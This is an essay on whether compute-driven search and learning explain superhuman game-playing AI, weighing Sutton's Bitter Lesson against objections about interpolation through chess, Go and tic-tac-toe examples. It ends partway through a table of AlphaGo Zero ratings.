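# Compute, reinforcement learning and superhuman AI: the evidence for and against brute-force progress

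## The claim that compute and learning suffice, and the objection that this is interpolation

Brute-force progress in artificial intelligence comes mainly from applying more calculation to a general method, and much less from programming in what people know about the task. Researchers call this calculation *compute* and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) or processor-hours. Since 1997, when IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, programs have overtaken the best human players at one game after another. The firms that build language models have invested large sums in the expectation that a similar approach will work for mathematics, programming and science.

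Some people take this record to show that general methods, given enough compute, can reach and then surpass human skill in almost any field where someone can set them a goal. Others reply that such systems only interpolate between situations covered in their training, so a win at Go or a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) is weak evidence of general capability. The disagreement matters in practice because many AI forecasts use compute as their main input. If progress depends mostly on compute, forecasters can predict much of it from the growth of computing budgets.

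### Sutton's essay

The best-known statement of the case for compute is Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Sutton argued that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, yet most researchers plan as if the amount available to them were constant. If it were constant, adding human knowledge of the domain would be almost the only way to improve performance. But over a period a little longer than one research project, the available computation grows so much that methods able to use it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

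Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the machine that beat Kasparov relied on massive, deep search. This dismayed researchers who had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, and they complained that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, and its programs also learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat entrants with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge and even more on computation. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or hand-designed features, which the field has since replaced with neural networks that learn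 their own features.

Sutton sees a common sequence in these histories. Researchers build their knowledge into a system, which helps at once and pleases them. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. The breakthrough then comes from scaling up search or learning. Search means examining many possible continuations or candidate answers before choosing one, and learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they "seem to scale arbitrarily". More compute lets a system search through more options and practise more, with no obvious limit.

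Sutton's claim leaves room for human ideas. He wants researchers to build in "only the meta-methods", procedures that can discover the structure of a domain for themselves, and somebody has to invent those. He allows that human knowledge and compute "need not run counter to each other", though he thinks that in practice they compete for researchers' time. His own account of vision keeps convolution, a human design that applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. His claim is also limited to methods that keep improving as compute grows. Sutton gives no rate at which compute turns into skill and no date by which the general method overtakes the specialised one, both of which a forecaster would want.

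### Learning and search in one small game

Tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) is small enough to show how learning and search work. Sutton and Andrew Barto use it in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (2018). Reinforcement learning is training in which a system tries actions, receives a single number as a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. No teacher points out the right move, and the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, as when an early move decides a game.

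Sutton and Barto's player, who has the Xs, keeps a table with one number for every position of the board. This number is the position's *value*, an estimate of how good the situation is: here, the probability of winning from it. Positions with three Xs in a row have the value 1. Positions with three Os in a row, and full boards without a winner, have 0. All others start at 0.5. To move, the player compares the positions it could reach and usually picks the one with the highest value. Now and then it picks another at random, because otherwise it might never find out what lies that way. After each ordinary move it corrects the value of the position it came from:

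V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Sₜ is the position before the move, Sₜ₊₁ is the position after it, and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α = 0.1 and the player wins from a position valued at 0.5, that value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. The next time a game reaches this position from an earlier one also valued at 0.5, the earlier position's value rises to 0.505. Over many games, the win thus affects the values of positions closer and closer to the opening. Against any fixed opponent, if α shrinks properly over time, the values settle on the true chances of winning and the player's choices settle on the best moves.

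The *policy* is the rule that chooses a move in each position. In general, a policy gives the probability of each action, and this one assigns nearly all the probability to the move with the highest value. The idea needs hardly any compute. In 1961 Donald Michie and Roger Chambers built a learner for the same game out of 304 matchboxes, one for each layout of the board.

In *self-play*, the learner plays against itself or an earlier version of itself. This opponent is always available and improves as the learner does, so nobody has to collect records of expert games. But the opponent also keeps changing, and the convergence result above holds for a fixed opponent. The learner also practises only in positions that its own play leads to.

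A program can also play tic-tac-toe by search, without learning. The game has only 765 essentially different positions, so a computer can follow every line of play to its end and work back, assuming the best reply at each turn (the minimax procedure). Such a program never loses, but it may win less often against a weak opponent than the learner does, because it avoids every position from which it could lose, even one where that opponent always blunders. Many strong game programs combine the methods by searching some moves ahead and using a value estimate to judge the positions where the search stops.

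Neither the table nor the complete search is feasible in a larger game. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. In the 1990s Gerry Tesauro replaced the table with a neural network, and his program, by Sutton and Barto's account, eventually played better than the best humans. The network could choose moves in new positions by using what it had stored about similar ones. Sutton and Barto add that success in games of this size depends closely on how well the system generalises from past experience. The objection about interpolation arises here, because the program's skill in a new position depends on some similarity to old ones.

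### What people still supply

A week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems still depend on human ingenuity, only in different places. People designed the front end of image-recognition networks so that an object counts as the same wherever it appears in the frame. Making a network learn this too would increase the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). People also choose the architecture and the training regime, and collect and label the examples. Brooks cites a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No human driver makes that error, because stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white, but the network lacked colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. It could perhaps learn this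 from a far larger set of pictures, but Brooks considers collecting them another way of building in human knowledge, and calls it "sleight of hand" not to count it.

Shimon Whiteson, a reinforcement-learning researcher at Oxford, made a related objection on Twitter the same month. He argued that researchers had tried many human ideas, discarded most and kept a few, and that modern systems depend on those few as much as on compute.

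Humans also supply the reward, as the tic-tac-toe player shows. Sutton and Barto chose to score a draw as 0, the same as a loss. With that reward, a player that can no longer win gains nothing by drawing instead of losing, but it would if a draw scored a half. Someone also had to supply the rules and a test of who has won. These take almost no effort to write down for a board game, but for much other work nobody has a scorer of comparable quality. Sutton and Barto write that reinforcement learning "by no means entails a tabula rasa view" of intelligence.

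Much of Brooks's argument is compatible with Sutton's text. Sutton is writing about knowledge of the domain, such as what makes a chess position good, and Brooks about human ingenuity of every kind. A team may put in less knowledge of chess while its engineers work harder on networks and chips. The sharper disagreement is over resources. Brooks wanted researchers to count everything the approach requires: billions of examples where a person needs a handful, training runs that only very large companies can afford, and 2,500 watts for a self-driving car's computers against 20 for a brain. Moore's law was also already slowing, and he judged the approach unsustainable, but investors funded it anyway. In a February 2026 essay for the economics site Econlib, an economist rereading Sutton credits much of the pace of progress to capital, and puts private American investment in AI at possibly more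 than 100 billion dollars a year. The economist also finds that Sutton was right about the direction, and that human insight has moved to shaping and steering large systems, which is close to what Brooks described in 2019. The objection about resources bears on how long the growth can continue, but it doesn't settle how much of the past progress came from compute.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes on computing, points out that the word "ultimately" in Sutton's claim could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue combined its search with some 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them from chess experts, and Nielsen guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that a self-taught program would have lost badly to it in 1997. He also thinks Sutton's examples are selective. In factoring whole numbers, better algorithms from human understanding have brought far more progress than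 faster chips. Danilo Rezende of the AI company DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Nielsen ends up treating the lesson as a heuristic, which seems about right, since four histories chosen in hindsight are weak evidence for a law.

### Three meanings of "interpolation"

A critic who calls the result interpolation can accept that compute produced the skill and still deny that the skill extends beyond the training material. But "mere interpolation" has at least three meanings, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

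In the geometric sense, a system interpolates when a new case lies inside the convex hull of the training cases. Each case is a point with one coordinate for every number that describes it. For an image, the coordinates are the brightnesses of its pixels. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training points, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

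Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that in high dimensions new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of earlier ones. They start from a 1988 theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of n earlier ones tends to 1 if n is above 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if n is below it. This threshold is about 50 points at d = 20 and about 11 trillion at d = 100, though these figures are only rough because the theorem describes a limit. Even the tiny colour images in standard collections such as CIFAR have 3,072 coordinates.

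Real images gave the same result. The researchers took CIFAR, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet, kept an increasing number of pixels from each image, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. The share fell exponentially and became negligible well before they reached the full image. They also tested a network's internal descriptions of the images, which might be more orderly than the pixels. From the 512 numbers that a pretrained network computes for each image, they picked 10, 20 or 30 at random. For ImageNet, 90 per cent of test images lay inside the hull with 10 numbers, 26 per cent with 20, and 1 per cent with 30. For MNIST, 14 per cent were still inside with 30 numbers, though with a wide margin of error.

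This answers the geometric version of the objection, but rather too easily. If a board game position is described by yes-or-no coordinates, such as whether there is a black stone on a given point, every position is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is an average of other corners, so any position new to a program counts as extrapolation, even if it differs from a familiar one by a single stone. Balestriero and colleagues found much the same for points along a curve that winds through many dimensions. A new point between two close neighbours on the curve can easily lie outside the hull, though most people would call that interpolation.

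A point outside the hull may also be only slightly outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that test images lie outside even in a space of 64 features, and calls the extrapolation "significant yet limited". *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) pointed to the cause, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies near its surface, so new cases fall outside the hull even when they come from the same source as the old ones. In the geometric sense, a correct answer outside the hull counts against the claim that a system is interpolating, and nearly every correct answer is outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is no guide to how well a system generalises, and they hope for a better geometric definition.

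Most critics use "interpolation" in a statistical sense, to mean that the system works on cases like those it trained on and fails on others. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines useful terms for this. Local generalisation is handling new examples from a known distribution after dense sampling of it, as when a classifier that has seen many pictures of cats and dogs sorts new ones. Broad generalisation is handling situations the designers could not foresee within a wide category of tasks, as in Chollet's example of making coffee in a strange kitchen. Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet thought that even the most advanced systems had not reached broad generalisation. He also distinguished what is new to the system from what is new to its developers, since developers who know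 the test can build the answers into the system.

The economist Joshua Gans has built a model of a similar idea, described on Econlib. In the model, known points are scattered across a landscape of questions, and answers become unreliable in the gaps between them. Scale adds points and narrows the average gap, so average quality rises. Errors persist, however, and users encounter them more often than the average gap suggests, because wide gaps cover more of the landscape than narrow ones. Such a system could improve on every benchmark and still fail on a question close to one it had just answered well.

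Sustained success on cases from a different source than the training data would be evidence against interpolation in the statistical sense, especially if the developers had not seen those cases either. A sharp drop in performance after a change that should not matter, such as putting tape on a stop sign, is evidence for it. Both tests require some measure of how similar a case is to the training data, and it is hard to say what would be dissimilar for a system trained on a large part of the written internet. In self-play, the program generates its own training positions, so a good test is an opponent who steers the game into positions that self-play rarely reaches.

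The remaining sense of interpolation, which can be called methodological, is about invention. A system interpolates in this sense if every method it finds was already in its data or its starting model, and training only makes it choose the good methods more reliably. A program that correctly applied textbook techniques to every new kind of problem would generalise very well but would still be interpolating in this sense.

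A workable definition of "already in" is that the method appears in the examples, or that the starting model produces it within a stated number of attempts. The number must be stated because a model that gives every possible answer some tiny probability will eventually produce any answer. A looser definition would count whatever is implied, as the rules of tic-tac-toe imply perfect play, and then nothing could ever be new. Under the stricter definition, two kinds of observation would count against the methodological sense. A program that learned without human examples might arrive at a strategy that experts did not know and that they find sound when they examine it. Or a model might, after training, regularly solve problems that its starting version fails to solve in a very large number of attempts.

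A tic-tac-toe program that searches every possible game shows how much these meanings differ. It finds perfect play by calculation alone, with no human games to copy. Chollet does not call this generalisation, because no position involves any uncertainty for the program or its author.

### What to ask of each case

A victory or a benchmark score bears on this dispute only together with some facts about how it came about.

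1. Was the result superhuman, meaning better than the best humans at a stated task under stated conditions? The conditions include who the human opponents were, how much time and hardware each side had, and whether the people could study the program beforehand.
2. What supplied the gain: training, search, or human data? A developer pays for training once and for search at every move, while human examples may simply run out. Two systems of equal strength can therefore imply quite different forecasts. Where possible, the evidence should come from experiments that remove one ingredient and measure the loss.
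3. Did the skill hold outside the training conditions? Altered rules, opponents who set out to exploit the program, and problems written after training ended all test this. A program can beat every champion and still fail here, and such a failure would support the statistical form of the objection however strong the program's ordinary play.

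## Chess without self-play: exhaustive search and large-scale imitation

Two kinds of program have reached a high standard at chess without self-play. Deep Blue searched many moves ahead before each move. Some neural networks of the 2020s hardly search at all and instead imitate the moves or judgements of other players. Comparing the two kinds helps to separate what search contributes from what examples contribute.

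### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue used minimax, which also solves tic-tac-toe, but it could not follow a chess game to its end. It looked ahead a limited number of plies (a ply is one turn by one player), scored the positions it reached, and worked back from those scores.

Exhaustive search is difficult in chess because there are so many positions. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so each extra ply multiplies the work by about 35. Looking 12 plies ahead means scoring 35¹² positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and would have needed more than 500 years to score them all.

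Alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the chosen move. Suppose the program has worked out that one move leaves it at least level. It turns to another move and finds that the opponent's first reply wins a knight. The opponent may have even better replies, but the program can skip them, because this move is already worse than the one it has. The saving is greatest if the program always looks at the best move first. A search of d plies then has to score only

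35^⌈d/2⌉ + 35^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

positions, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Each ply now multiplies the work by about √35, or 5.9. Twelve plies take 3.7 billion positions, which is 18 seconds at Deep Blue's speed. No program knows the best move in advance, so real programs order the moves by the results of shallower searches and fall somewhat short of the ideal.

A search that stops at the same depth everywhere makes gross errors. If the last move it considers is queen takes pawn, it counts a pawn as won, even if the opponent can take the queen next. Deep Blue therefore followed some lines well past the normal depth, for example during an exchange of pieces or where a player had only one good reply.

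Deep Blue scored positions with an evaluation function that combined thousands of features, such as the safety of the king. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, had at first cared most about speed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), he recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, the champion program of the early 1980s, ran a thousand times faster. For the 1997 chip, however, speed mattered less to the designers than fitting all the chess knowledge onto a single chip. They tried to include every evaluation term in the chess books, added terms for the known weaknesses of computers, and left connections for extra circuits in case new weaknesses appeared. Grandmasters, including Joel Benjamin, helped the team tune the evaluation. The finished machine was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes, each with 16 chess chips, for a total of 480. It skipped most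 lines of play and depended on human judgement of what makes a position good, although people usually call its method exhaustive search or brute force.

### What another ply is worth

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent.

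Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories, who built Belle with Joe Condon, used this scale to measure the value of depth. In 1982 he arranged matches between versions of Belle that differed by one ply, at depths from 3 to 8. According to Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, each extra ply added 246 points on average, and a second experiment at depths from 4 to 9 gave 217. ("Self-play" in that title means only that versions of a program play each other to measure their strength. The program learns nothing from the games.) The gain hardly shrank with depth in Thompson's results, although most people had expected it to. If each extra ply takes about six times the computation, a machine a thousand times faster than Belle can look almost four plies further. If the gains continued in a straight line, that machine would be some 900 points stronger, enough to take a master past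 the world champion.

These experiments were too small. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and Heinz estimates that detecting diminishing returns reliably takes at least 1,000 games per match. He therefore ran 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a leading commercial program of the time.

| Depths in plies | Games | Score of the deeper version | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 159 |
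| 7 against 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 169 |
| 8 against 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 against 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 against 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 against 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 against 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 84 |

The returns from deeper search clearly diminish. With 95 per cent confidence, an extra ply improved results less from depth 9 upward than at depths 6 and 7. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, with draws rising from 31 to 52 per cent, while its losses stayed at about 11 per cent at most depths. Some of the decline may therefore come from chess itself, if two accurate players tend to draw. In tests with another program, Crafty, each extra ply between depths 9 and 14 still changed the preferred move in about 15 to 17 per cent of positions, with hardly any decline.

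For a forecaster, the gain per doubling of computation is more useful than the gain per ply. Early experiments with two other programs gave 156 points per doubling of time in 1988 and 109 per doubling of speed in 1994. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that the usual estimate was 50 points around 2004 and nearer 30 ten years later. The last row of the table agrees fairly well, since 84 points per ply, at six times the computation per ply, is about 33 points per doubling. These figures come from different programs and opponents, and a program's lead over a shallower version of itself may not carry over to other players. But together they indicate that strength kept rising with compute, and that each further gain of the same size took a larger multiple of compute.

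Deeper search could also make up, at least partly, for missing chess knowledge. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, a program that considered only selected moves, and then beat it convincingly in a play-off. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this "perhaps the best evidence yet" that deeper search more than compensates for an apparent lack of knowledge, and adds that AI researchers were slow to accept the idea. A single play-off is weak evidence, however. A 1990 experiment compared the program Hitech with Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, and found that an extra ply of search added 195 rating points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. This is consistent with the idea, but each match had only 16 games, so the difference could be chance.

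### The match against Kasparov

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. Kasparov was the best human player, and the games were played at normal tournament speed. The conditions were uneven, though, because the IBM team could study decades of Kasparov's games and he had almost none by the new machine.

Six games are also weak evidence of which side was stronger. Deep Blue scored 58 per cent, and the formula Heinz uses for his matches gives a 95 per cent range of about 19 to 98 per cent, which is itself unreliable with so few games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* makes a similar point, that the win does not imply a higher rating than Kasparov's. Based on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's records, it concludes that the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006. A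 machine first beat the champion in a match in 1997, but it took about nine more years to show beyond much doubt that machines were better.

A grandmaster looks at a tiny fraction of the positions that Deep Blue examined, and Sutton recalled the complaint that brute force is not how people play. That doesn't weaken a claim of superhuman play, which concerns only results at a stated task. It is a fair objection to the system's generality, because Deep Blue's chips and evaluation function were useful only for chess. Minimax and alpha-beta pruning work in many two-player games, but someone has to supply a good evaluation function for each one. The objection about interpolation hardly applies, because outside its library of openings and endings Deep Blue calculated each position afresh and did not depend on similar games.

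Later progress in chess came partly from better software. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that a modern version of Stockfish, an open-source program in the same search tradition as Deep Blue, could run on a 486 desktop computer from 1994 and match the Deep Blue of 1997. A sequel, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8 at 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions and at about 3,000 with its compute cut to that of a 1997 PC. By these figures, better software gave the same improvement as two to three orders of magnitude more compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. They are one writer's estimates, and they leave out the compute used to improve Stockfish, whose developers test changes over thousands of games. Even so, far less hardware than IBM's supercomputer could have matched Deep Blue, and a forecast based on hardware alone would have missed this.

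### Imitating a strong program

A program can also learn to imitate the evaluations of another program that searches, instead of searching during the game itself. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, extracted about 530 million positions, and used Stockfish 16 to evaluate every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimated win probabilities, one for each move. The labelling would have taken 8,864 days on a single processor.

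They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to reproduce the estimates. The largest version had 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Given a position and a legal move, the model outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chance, from 0 to 100 per cent. To play, it scores every legal move once and picks the best, without examining the opponent's replies.

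Against human opponents on Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895. It also found the complete solution to 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had occurred in training, so memorisation cannot explain the result. Interpolation in the statistical sense still could, because the games and puzzles came from the same website as the training data, which sampled that kind of position very densely. In Chollet's terms this is local generalisation, though it is impressive because a small difference between chess positions can reverse the result.

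The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions that a program would play on, the human and computer rating pools may not match, and programs may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely. Stockfish, with the settings that produced the labels, was rated 2713 against such programs. Under the Elo formula, that 414-point gap gives the network an expected score of about 8 per cent against this version of Stockfish. Stockfish's rating rose to 2940 when it could spend a similar total time on the position as a whole.

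Larger networks played better, but the gains shrank. In a tournament among the programs, the rating rose from 2025 with 9 million parameters to 2259 with 136 million and 2299 with 270 million. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would be enough to close the gap to Stockfish or whether that would take new ideas.

Some of the failures follow directly from the lack of search and memory. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers added a check for this. In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves fall in the top range of winning chance, and the network may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, if the network rated its five best moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, the program played the one Stockfish preferred. The system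 therefore did use search, but only after the network had reached a winning position.

A stronger criticism is that the method only moved search from play to training. Every label came from a search program that people had to build first. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team (2024) describe the work as distilling a search-based algorithm and contrast it with their own aim of playing strength. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program whose networks learn from self-play. One of these networks, judging positions without further search, scored 2418 in the same tournament, 119 points above the imitator. With a search of 400 simulated continuations per move, Leela scored 2858, so search added 440 points even to a network that already judged positions well.

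Ruoss and colleagues report that the Leela team's newer transformers outperform the DeepMind networks at similar size and with less computation, because of chess-specific design choices. That supports Brooks's point about human ingenuity. The Leela team also shows positions in which its networks recognise long-term plans or fortresses (defensive set-ups that the stronger side cannot break) that leading minimax programs miss. These examples are selected, but they suggest that a trained network can sometimes judge a position's long-term prospects better than a deep search can.

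### Stronger than every player it copied

Ruoss and colleagues' network had a teacher that was better than any human. It is less obvious that a program could learn from weak players and surpass them all. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that it can, within limits. They used about a billion Lichess games and trained transformers of 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, character by character. The models received no rules, no picture of the board and no reward for winning. Each saw only games by players below a rating limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. (These are Glicko-2 ratings, which work much like Elo.)

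The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, but only at a low *temperature*, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of move. At temperature 1, a model plays each move about as often as it predicts the players in its data would. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

The reason is a matter of averages. If k players contribute equally, a perfect imitator learns the mixture of their habits:

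f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k

Here fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i chooses move y in position x. An exact imitator samples from this mixture, so its result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's.

An imitator that always chooses the most likely move can play better than the players it learned from. Suppose every position has ten legal moves, one of them good. One player always finds the good move in openings and plays at random in endings, and another does the reverse. If half of all positions are openings, each player finds the good move 55 per cent of the time. Averaging the two players' choices gives the good move a probability of 0.55 and each bad move 0.05, in openings and endings alike. An imitator that always takes the most likely move therefore finds the good move every time. This works like a vote, because the random errors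 are spread over many moves while the good choices add up.

The vote works only if the players' errors differ. If most of them make the same mistake, the imitator makes it too. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why the model with a limit of 1500 failed to exceed its players. A 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes extra random mistakes, but the same may not be true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, moves did vary less in the games with the higher limit. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because there were only three sets of games and the positions compared were mostly from openings and endgames.

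The proof also assumes that every player has a known habit in every position, but most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data. To take a vote among players there, the network must again generalise from similar positions. Low temperature helped most at a few critical moments. In 100 games by the 1000-limit model, it raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 in some positions. The share of moves matching Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent.

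Zhang and colleagues found that lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers in a reading test, so the benefit of removing random error is not limited to chess. But that test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training data. The researchers say their results are not evidence that models can devise solutions a human expert could not. The chess result is therefore still interpolation in the methodological sense, because the good moves were already in the data and the model only chose them more consistently.

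A model that imitates chess players can become stronger than any one of them. The measured lead was about 450 to 500 points over players rated up to 1000, about 200 over players rated up to 1300, and zero over players rated up to 1500. A 450-point lead means an expected score of 93 per cent. But the resulting models were still slightly weaker than Stockfish on its easiest setting, which was rated about 1550. The only imitator in this section that reached grandmaster level copied a much stronger program and remained about 400 points below it.

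## Go and chess by self-play: AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and their weaknesses

The chess programs that learned by imitation needed either a stronger player to copy or many weaker ones. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, instead produced their own training examples by playing against themselves and searching. They became stronger than any earlier program that had learned from human games.

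The work began with Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are called its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and nobody had managed to write an evaluation function for it as good as Deep Blue's for chess.

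### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

The first AlphaGo relied on human examples. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the moves of human experts, then improved it by reinforcement learning (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). A separate value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a game, a tree search used the policy network to pick moves worth examining and judged the resulting positions by combining the value network with fast simulated games.

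AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4–1 in Seoul. Five games alone are weak evidence, since a player equal to Lee would win at least four of them about 19 per cent of the time. Stronger evidence came in January 2017, when a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat leading professionals 60–0 in online games.

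The best-known move of the Seoul match is AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. In a DeepMind article, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) credit it with overturning hundreds of years of thinking, and quote Lee's reaction: "Surely AlphaGo is creative." Silver told *Wired* after the match that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. Whether the move counts as interpolation in the methodological sense depends on how many attempts one allows the starting model. A network trained on human games would have produced move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, but identifying it as a good move took further training and search.

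### The training loop of AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero did away with the human games. It has a single network, whose parameters θ start as random numbers. The network takes a position s, including the seven positions before it, and gives two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The policy p assigns a probability to each of 362 moves (the 361 points and a pass). The value v estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss and +1 is a win.

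The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time and spends most of its effort on promising lines. For each move a from a position s, the search stores three numbers: P, the probability the network gave the move; N, the number of times the search has tried it; and Q, the average value of the positions reached through it. Each simulation starts from the current position and, at every step, follows the move with the highest

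Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The sum under the root counts all visits to moves from s so far, and the constant c sets how much the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the network rates as probable and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to a move accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and includes its value in the average Q of every move on the path, counted from the point of view of the player who made that move.

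Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. The network gave move A a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it 80 times with an average value of 0.1. Its score is 0.1 + 0.6 × 10/81, or 0.17. Move B has a probability of 0.1 and 4 visits with an average value of 0, so its score is 0 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.20. The search tries B next. If it finds a strong continuation worth 0.9, the average for B rises to 0.18 and its score to 0.35, so the search keeps exploring B. Within a few hundred simulations, a move the network gave a low probability can become the most visited one.

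In training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds in total. Each move's share of the search visits then became its new probability, and these probabilities together were called π. For the first 30 moves of a game the program chose its move at random according to π, and after that it played the most visited move. The designers also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried. At the end of the game, the rules determined the result z. For each stored position, z was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.

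Each position from the game thus became a training example (s, π, z). Training adjusted θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises a difference between the network's move probabilities and those of the search. If the search gave two moves probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the network gave them 0.8 and 0.2, this term would be 1.19. Its minimum, 0.61, is reached when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term, with a small constant k, keeps the parameters from growing large, which helps prevent overfitting.

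After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far. If the new network won more than 55 per cent of them, it replaced the old one and generated the next self-play games, 25,000 at a time.

### Why the loop can improve without examples

The search usually picks better moves than the network does alone, because it checks what could follow. Once the network has learned to predict the search's result, a single evaluation gives roughly the judgement that previously took 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from this better judgement and finds still better moves with the same number of simulations. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned from a search that improved along with its network, whereas Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from a search program, Stockfish, that stayed the same throughout.

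The self-play loop could reinforce the network's errors if nothing outside the network corrected them. The rules of the game provide that correction by determining who won each finished game. Information about the results then spreads from the ends of games towards their openings, much as it does in the tic-tac-toe player's table of values.

But this reasoning doesn't guarantee perfect play. The network learns when the search selects different moves from its own, or when a game's result differs from its prediction. If the network and the search make the same mistake, and self-play rarely reaches a position that would reveal it, training provides little data to correct it.

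### Results in Go

Silver and colleagues first trained a version of AlphaGo Zero for three days, over 4.9 million games. By their measurements, after 36 hours it was stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours it beat that program 100–0 under the time limits of the Seoul match, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) against the older program's 48. They then trained a larger network for 40 days, over 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

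A tournament with five seconds per move gave these ratings:

| Program | Human games in training | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | yes | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
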